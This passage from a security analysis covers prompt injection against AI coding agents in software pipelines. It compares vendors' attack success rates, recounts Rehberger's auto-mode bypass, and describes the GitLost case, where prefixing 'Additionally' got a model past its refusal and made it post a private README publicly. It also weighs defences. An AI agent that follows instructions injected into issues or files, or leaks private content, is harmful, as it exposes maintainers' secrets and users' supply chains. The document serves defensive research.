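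Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so these figures describe an older generation of models. Vendors' own tests of newer ones show lower rates in some cases:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% |
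| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Instructions in material the agent reads | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions in material the agent reads | 2.87% |

The Claude figures are from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). The GPT-5.6 figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the GPT-6 result as a share of attacks resisted. OpenAI's models are far better at resisting users' direct attempts to override the rules, which succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent receives a stranger's issue as material to read, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for a pipeline.

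Readers can't use the table to rank the two companies, because their tests differ. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of input and used attacks the company already knew. Safeguards around the model can also change the result. In Anthropic's browser tests, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 alone and 0.5% with safeguards on. Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

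Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2026, after making "auto mode" the default in most Claude Code plans. In this mode, software decides whether to block an agent's action. Willison (2026) quotes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Those attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario counts as one test, the Wilson method that Isbarov and colleagues use still allows a true rate as high as about 5%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop a project's own instructions from sending an agent to install a malicious package. Twelve days after the change of default, Johann Rehberger published an attack. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude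 Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls him one of the most credible researchers in the field. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, says the attack worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

A model's resistance can also depend on where it runs. Isbarov and colleagues put the same request for a token in pull request text on three platforms. Claude Code refused it every time on GitHub and GitLab but complied in all five runs on Hugging Face. They suspect the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from its owner's configuration, but they did not confirm this.

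So the second premise is weaker than it was in 2025, but it still holds. A casual attacker will now usually fail against a leading model, but one who rehearses the attack first probably won't. Attackers who target software supply chains have shown that they do prepare.

### Who chooses the permissions

Vendors can object that they don't decide what authority an agent has. A project's maintainers write the workflow file, set the token's permissions, and decide whether strangers may start the agent. Almanac's maintainers, for example, copied an overly broad token from an older workflow. On this view, the common factor is careless configuration.

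This is hard to accept as a full explanation because the vendors' own workflows were faulty too. OpenAI's labeler and Anthropic's issue sorter were in the companies' own repositories, and GitHub and Google distributed faulty workflows as examples. If the companies that build the agents can't configure them safely, volunteer maintainers probably can't either.

Maintainers also rarely add protection of their own. Of the 881 workflows with a path for outsiders' text, only 56 (6.4%) had an effective guard written by the maintainers, while 335 (38.0%) had one built into the action. The objection is correct that projects choose how much authority to grant and that some grant very little, but it doesn't apply to projects that accept a vendor's default or copy its example.

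### What the existing checks can detect

Some independent checks on the agent do exist, so the premise that there are none is false if taken literally. Codex runs in a sandbox, and GitHub had put three protections around its Copilot agent before Guan got past them. Permission lists and secret scanners are also independent of the model.

However, these checks test whether a command, file or connection is permitted, not whether the agent is acting for the maintainers or for a stranger. Almanac's sorter, for example, is permitted to post a comment in both cases. The argument depends only on the narrower premise that no independent check can determine whose purpose the agent is serving, and this seems true of every vendor's agent that researchers have examined in a pipeline. A check on permissions can still keep the damage small if the permissions are narrow enough.

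In practice people approve too much, although a human who approves each action could in principle tell the difference. In the study behind Anthropic's change of default, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced the one the agent had asked to run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, far more than the testers refused, but would still have let through about one in nine.

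### Separate fixes and older attacks

The flaws can belong to one class even though each had its own fix. SQL injection is a single class of flaw, yet programmers spent years repairing it one web form at a time. According to David C, it became rare only after a decade of stolen data led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches from AI applications whose designers ignore prompt injection.

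Knowing how to hijack one vendor's agent helps in attacking the next, which suggests one class of flaw rather than unrelated bugs. Guan started with one Anthropic product and then used the same method on agents from Google and GitHub, and Wang and colleagues found 343 unreported cases by searching for a single pattern. Fixes also tend to move the problem. Isbarov and colleagues point out that during their work, the files an agent may treat as trusted guidance grew from Markdown documents to include custom commands and custom tools. A rule that blocks today's list of files will miss whatever vendors add next. Vendors can't simply stop trusting such files, because an agent that ignored a project's real conventions would be much less useful.

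Another objection to treating these flaws as one class is that some attacks involve no AI. The TanStack attacker took over a release without any agent, and the Radware campaign targeted ordinary scripts. One could therefore argue that the real weakness is that pipelines give too much authority to jobs that strangers can start, and that agents are incidental.

This view is largely right about the later steps of an attack, which don't depend on an agent, but wrong about the entry point. Passing a stranger's text strictly as data protects a script from injection but doesn't protect an agent. Agentic workflow injection is best seen as one branch of the confused deputy problem. Some remedies for older branches, such as tokens with fewer permissions, also work for this one, but others don't.

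### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre is still the clearest official statement. He doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, so he tells organizations to treat it as a permanent risk and to distrust any product whose seller claims to stop it. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

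Dziemian and colleagues include staff from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (CAISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that developers also need defenses in the system's design. Researchers at the vendors therefore accept much of the argument. The competition showed that 13 models had the flaw, but it can't show that the flaw is permanent.

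The companies' product teams vary more:

- Anthropic is the most confident. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".
- OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 that limits outgoing connections. Its help page acknowledges that hostile instructions can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and affect its answers. Willison infers that the default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.
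- In late 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in its Antigravity coding tool and said it was working on them.

Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is appropriate for an agent holding a publishing token, where one successful attack can reach every user. It is too strict for a sorter that can only apply labels, where occasional mistakes are tolerable.

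David C's argument gives a good reason to expect that training alone will never produce a guarantee, but it isn't a proof. Someone may build a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally, or models may become so resistant that attackers turn to easier targets. Neither outcome would refute the argument that the agents projects run today share a design.

### The dispute over responsibility

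A shared design divides responsibility for the flaws, whereas if they were separate bugs, each vendor would answer for its own code. Willison argues that vendors can do nothing to protect users who combine tools themselves, so those users have to avoid the dangerous combination. Wang and colleagues put more of the burden on the developers of actions. They want actions to exclude strangers by default and to return answers in a fixed form that a script can check, such as a list of valid labels.

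Both positions are reasonable, but for different cases. Someone who connects an email account, a web browser and a code repository has built a combination that no vendor designed. When a project installs an official action from an official example, the vendor chose the combination and is in the best position to know what it can do. If the maintainers then turn off a documented safeguard, as Almanac's maintainers did by admitting everyone, they take on much of the responsibility.

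Google's response shows the division of responsibility shifting. Its action originally had no default control over who could start it, which left that decision to each project. After Wang and colleagues' report, Google updated its security guidelines to cover the missing control. A safe default would also protect maintainers who don't read the guidelines.

### A catalogue built around products

The CVE system works when somebody else has to install an update. A flaw in a workflow file often affects only the repository that contains it, so there may be nothing for anyone else to install. None of Guan's three thefts received a CVE at the time, and neither did Depi's chain against Codex.

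Similar flaws have received CVE numbers one repository at a time. Among the 26 cases that maintainers responded to, Wang and colleagues list one CVE for the medical-imaging tool nnU-Net, another for the model-training toolkit XTuner, and seven cases with a CVE pending. Three of those seven are in workflow files called `summary.yml`, the name of GitHub's faulty template. One mistake may therefore end up with several CVE numbers, while most of the projects that copied it have none.

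For a maintainer, this makes the CVE catalogue a poor guide to the danger. Many security tools compare the versions of a project's libraries with a list of CVEs, but a copied workflow has no version number to compare because it belongs to the project that copied it. Closing one CVE, as Anthropic did with the Hugging Face leak, also leaves the underlying weakness in place. The CWE catalogue records that weakness but doesn't alert anyone to it.

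### Whether several vendors spread the risk

Companies often buy from a second supplier to reduce the risk of relying on one, but this is much less useful for coding agents because agents from different vendors share a design. If their bugs were unrelated, an attack on one agent would fail against the other.

Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Success rates ranged from 44% to 81%. When they repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, about half or more worked again, so switching vendors protected little better than running the same model twice. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

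An attacker who prepares against the toughest agent can therefore compromise many of the others with little extra effort. Participants also found one template that worked, with small changes, on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. It presented the situation to the model as a simulation. More recently, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described one attack that ran code through both Claude Code and Codex in their standard automatic modes.

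The risk also depends on how a project combines the agents. Adding a second vendor's agent increases the risk if either agent can change the code alone, because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If both must approve each change, the attacker has to fool both. If the agents failed independently, at rates of 0.5% and 2%, an attack would fool both once in 10,000 attempts. The transfer results suggest a rate closer to once in 250 to 450, because an attack that fools the stronger model will often work on the weaker one. A second vendor's approval is still worth having, and in Yang and colleagues' tests GPT-6-Sol caught most of the planted bugs that Sonnet 5 missed. But those reviewers were looking for hidden bugs, and no attacker was trying to give them instructions.

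## Which defences break the chain, and at what cost

An attack through Almanac's issue sorter depends on five links. A stranger has to be able to start the agent and get it to read their text, the agent needs useful tools or credentials, later steps have to accept its output, and the result has to reach a release. Reliably breaking any one link stops the attack, but usually also removes something the maintainers wanted from the agent.

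Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off for defences at the first three links. They used the nine GitInject attacks that arrive by pull request. Four of these steal credentials, four skew a review and one runs up the project's bill. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests or documentation that no longer matched the code.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
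|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Limit the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Ignore pull requests from outsiders | 0 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| All of those, and ignore outsiders | 0 | 3 |

One line in the checkout step prevents the token from being stored, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend adding it to every project, with or without an agent. The change did not interfere with any of the five tasks in this test, because none needed the stored token. Workflows that later push commits often need it, and their maintainers would have to supply the token to the push step explicitly.

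Limiting the agent's tools made it fail one task, which needed a shell. Removing Markdown files also caused one failure. Using both defences together still caused only one, so the same task probably failed each time. The results show what kind of work suffers, but five tasks are too few to show how much.

Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures as the baseline for projects that accept outside contributions. Two attacks still worked against this combination. One used the text of a pull request to skew a review, and the other ran up the project's bill. The first had worked on only three of the nine models, so a project with a stronger model might face only the second.

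### Who may start the agent

The filter that ignores outsiders stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would not stop a hostile instruction file that somebody had already merged. Adding the other three measures made the agent fail another task in this test and stopped no more attacks. They are still useful for cases the filter lets through, such as a maintainer asking the agent to look at a stranger's pull request.

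This filter is an easy choice for a company's internal project, but it defeats the purpose of Almanac's sorter, which the maintainers added to deal with strangers' issues.

Most projects with a filter got it from the action they installed. Of the 362 guarded workflows that Wang and colleagues found, 306 relied only on a control built into the action, 27 only on a condition the maintainers had written, and 29 on both.

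A project can also let strangers submit text but require a maintainer to add a label before the agent reads it. This keeps most of the service and takes a few seconds per issue. The maintainer has to read the raw text, including anything hidden in HTML comments. The workflow must also ignore later edits, or the stranger can change the issue after approval, much as RyotaK did with Claude.

To run up the bill, an attacker needs only a very long pull request and a model that starts reading it, so limiting the agent's tools doesn't help. Checking the length before the model starts does help, but it also rejects some large, legitimate contributions. GitHub's Agentic Workflows limit spending instead, to 1,000 AI credits per run by default. This caps the spending on one pull request, but an attacker can open more.

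### What the agent reads

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stops a stranger's CLAUDE.md from loading, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the agent. It misses custom commands and tools in other file types, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test as attack routes. Taking every file that configures the agent from the project's own branch, as Anthropic's action does for some of them, preserves the documentation changes but still requires a complete list of those files.

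Wang and colleagues advise passing the agent only an issue number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, and the harness can mark them as tool output. The fetching command is also a natural place to filter the text.

Passing the agent an issue number is a reasonable habit, but it does not break this link in the chain on its own, because the agent still reads the issue. RyotaK hijacked Anthropic's own issue sorter even though it fetched issues by number. The CARI results suggest that fetching could make matters worse if the issue imitates an error message.

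GitHub's fetch-time filter is called integrity filtering. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how it ranks content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by text from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, and finally accounts with no history in the project. The maintainers set a minimum level, and the agent never sees anything below it. A maintainer can raise a single issue to the approved level with a label or, if the project enables it, a thumbs-up.

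Unlike a model trained to spot injections, this filter ignores the wording, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing. But it can also shut out legitimate newcomers. GitHub Next suggests a filter level for issue triage that excludes accounts with no history, and this might well exclude the stranger who reported Almanac's February 29 bug.

The ranking also depends on which account posted the text, and that account may not belong to the person who wrote it. GitHub trusts some of its own bots, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's libraries. Dependabot's pull requests usually quote the library's release notes, so whoever writes those notes might get text into a project at the approved level. GitHub Next acknowledges that comments from a maintainer's hijacked account keep the maintainer's rank.

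### What the agent may do

Microsoft treats a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, tools for reading files or a way to communicate externally. Its researchers had already seen attempted prompt injections in public repositories that used agents from several vendors.

In GitInject, limiting the agent's tools stopped all four credential thefts but didn't change whose instructions the agent followed. Isbarov and colleagues warn that an attacker could still use the agent's remaining abilities, for example by having it write a file that a later step executes.

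A more thorough defence keeps the agent that reads strangers' text away from anything that can write to the project. In Almanac's case, the first job would run the agent with a read-only token and no shell. The agent would return only labels, in a fixed format. An ordinary program would check them against the project's list of twelve, reject any that aren't on it, and pass at most three to a second job on a fresh machine. The second job would take the issue number from GitHub's record of the event and attach the labels.

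A stranger who completely controlled the sorting agent could then mislabel his own issue. That is harmless unless a label triggers another process, such as a second agent that writes code. The maintainers would lose the sorting agent's ability to search the code or reply to the reporter.

This defence works only if the output format is narrow. An attacker can convey almost nothing through a list of labels, but a comment or a proposed code change can contain anything. A checking program can confirm that a comment is under 500 words and contains no web addresses, but not that it is true.

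### Why skewed reviews survive

Limiting the agent's tools and removing its permission to merge stopped none of the four review attacks in GitInject, because these attacks do harm by keeping the agent from giving a warning. A fixed output format wouldn't help either, since "no problems found" is a valid answer in any format a project might choose.

Filtering out instruction files stopped three of the four attacks; the fourth used the text of the pull request. The filter has to remove the files themselves. Skipping pull requests that change only instruction files fails, because the attacker can add a source code change to the same pull request.

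A reviewer still has to read the contribution itself. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that a project that accepts outside contributions needs either a person to check what the agent approved or an agent that only advises. The person has to read the code, not just the agent's summary, so the agent saves much less time than hoped.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to separate reading from writing. Maintainers describe a task in Markdown, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary workflow with explicit permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

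The agent runs behind a firewall in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner. A separate container holds the key for the model, adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them to the model's provider. Another container holds the credentials for any other services. An agent that reads all of its own environment variables should therefore find no keys or credentials to steal.

While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After it exits, ordinary programs check that the maintainers allowed each kind of queued change and that there aren't too many (for example, no more than three pull requests per run). They also remove secrets and unwanted content, such as web addresses. A separate job with its own permissions then carries out the allowed changes, which GitHub calls "safe outputs".

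According to GitHub, the compiler also warns about the familiar mistake of using `pull_request_target` without turning off the checkout step, and in strict mode it refuses to compile such a workflow.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the runner, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders. The agent can do more this way than in an empty container, but any folder GitHub forgets to hide could expose something sensitive.

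### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed how to get private code out of this system. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. Its requests included a question about the contents of a README file in a private repository. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its text in a public comment.

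The model refused the request when it appeared alone but complied when the researchers put "Additionally" in front of it. The word apparently made the request look like part of a task already under way.

The agent posted text from a private README in a public comment. The maintainers had given it permission to comment, so it did not have to steal a credential or escape from its container. A scanner that looks for keys and passwords would not flag a paragraph from a README. The separation between reading and writing held, but it did not prevent the leak because the agent had read private content and was allowed to write publicly.

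Levi calls the vulnerability critical and says the attacker needed no access or credentials, which is true except for the GitHub account needed to open an issue. But the broad read access was not on by default. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says an agent's tools can normally read the current repository and public ones, but need extra authorization for other private repositories. GitHub also says the built-in repository token can't reach other repositories, so somebody has to create a personal access token and give it to the workflow.

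Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that Noma used its own repositories rather than a real organization's, and attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording. That seems fairer than calling it a flaw in every agentic workflow. Still, an organization that wants one agent to answer questions about several projects would naturally configure it this way.

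GitHub's own theory explains what was missing. Integrity filtering is one half of a method called decentralized information flow control, which gives every agent and every piece of data two sets of tags. Integrity tags record how trustworthy something is, and secrecy tags record which private sources it may contain. If *S* stands for a set of secrecy tags, the agent may write to a destination only if

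*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination).

An agent allowed to read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule would have blocked the comment in GitLost whatever the agent had been told. GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows track secrecy but don't yet enforce this rule, so integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

Enforcing it would have stopped Noma's workflow from posting any public comment, even a harmless one, because the agent carries the tag whether or not it has used its access. The organization would have to run one agent to read private code and another to handle public communication.

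GitHub's public response was limited. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that Noma thought the flaw could not be fixed in code and had proposed a note in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note and did not reply to The Register's questions. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by the security company kiteworks, says GitHub updated its documentation afterward but doesn't say what changed.

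GitHub had already made this kind of access less likely. In June 2026, it announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* that these workflows could run on the built-in token. A project whose agent works in a single repository no longer has a reason to store a long-lived personal token, which may grant more access than the task requires. A workflow that reads other private repositories still needs additional authorization.

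### Guarding the release

If every defence before the release step fails, a project can still keep an attacker's code out of the published package. The protections at this step don't involve a model, so they work equally well against attacks that don't use an agent.

**Separate caches.** A release workflow should not reuse files that a less trusted workflow could have written. Almanac can download its libraries afresh for each release, which adds a few minutes every few weeks. For a project with nightly releases, that delay is more annoying, and a cache that only the release workflow can write to may be better. Either way, the issue sorter can't supply the files, but the libraries could still be malicious, since the registry may be distributing a compromised version, as PyPI did with LiteLLM.

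**Short-lived publishing identities.** Trusted publishing leaves no stored token to steal, and a stolen temporary credential is only useful until it expires, which on PyPI takes 15 minutes. The registry checks which workflow requests the credential but not whose code is running inside that workflow, as the TanStack attack showed.

Switching to trusted publishing does not revoke old tokens, such as the one Cline overlooked. npm lets a project block all publishing with tokens, which is safer than trying to find every copy.

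An attacker who publishes from his own computer with a stolen token can't produce a provenance attestation that names the project's release workflow. Users who require a valid attestation would therefore reject his package, but few users require one. npm, for example, installs packages without attestations and checks existing ones only when the user runs a separate command.

TanStack's users learned that a package with a valid attestation can still be unsafe. If a hijacked agent persuades Almanac's maintainers to merge a backdoor, the next release will contain the backdoor and still have an accurate attestation.

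**Human approval.** GitHub can hold a release job and withhold its secrets until a named person approves it. This stops an attacker who can start the release workflow but can't approve it. The registry's checks must include the approval, or an attacker can bypass it with a stolen token, as happened at Cline. Maintainers can do this by registering the protected release environment with PyPI or npm, so that a job outside it can't obtain a publishing credential.

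The person who approves a release usually sees a version number and a list of changes, neither of which would reveal a poisoned cache. Maintainers could catch one by building the same version on a second machine that shares no storage with the first, then comparing the two packages before publishing. This works only if the build gives identical results every time, which many projects would need some effort to achieve. It also can't detect malicious code in the source itself, because both packages would contain it.

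Users can also wait before installing new releases. Some package managers, including pnpm for JavaScript, can ignore versions below a chosen age. Cline replaced its unauthorized release after about eight hours, so a one-day delay would have protected anyone who used it. But a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else notices the problem before it ends.

### What the platforms changed by default

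Maintainers rarely add protections themselves, so default settings matter more than advice. In 2026, GitHub tightened the defaults for the checkout step, cache access and the `pull_request_target` trigger.

These changes do not include the easiest defence in GitInject, which is to turn off the setting that makes the checkout step save the repository token to disk. The setting was still on in the workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cline that Isbarov and colleagues tested. Turning it off by default would break workflows that use the saved token to push commits, which may be why GitHub has kept the current default.

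npm's main changes to tokens came slightly earlier. In late 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, revoked the older "classic" tokens and limited new tokens that can publish to 90 days. This reduces the danger from forgotten credentials but does little against a quick thief.

Among the agent vendors, Anthropic and Google changed which files and folders their agents trust, while OpenAI stopped Codex from editing AGENTS.md.

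Only one of GitHub's three changes, the restriction on the cache, affects Almanac's sorter, because the sorter starts from an issue and doesn't check out a stranger's code. No default has overridden the maintainers' own choices. They could fix the worst of these in an afternoon by reducing the token's permissions, removing the sorter's shell access and checking the labels against a list.
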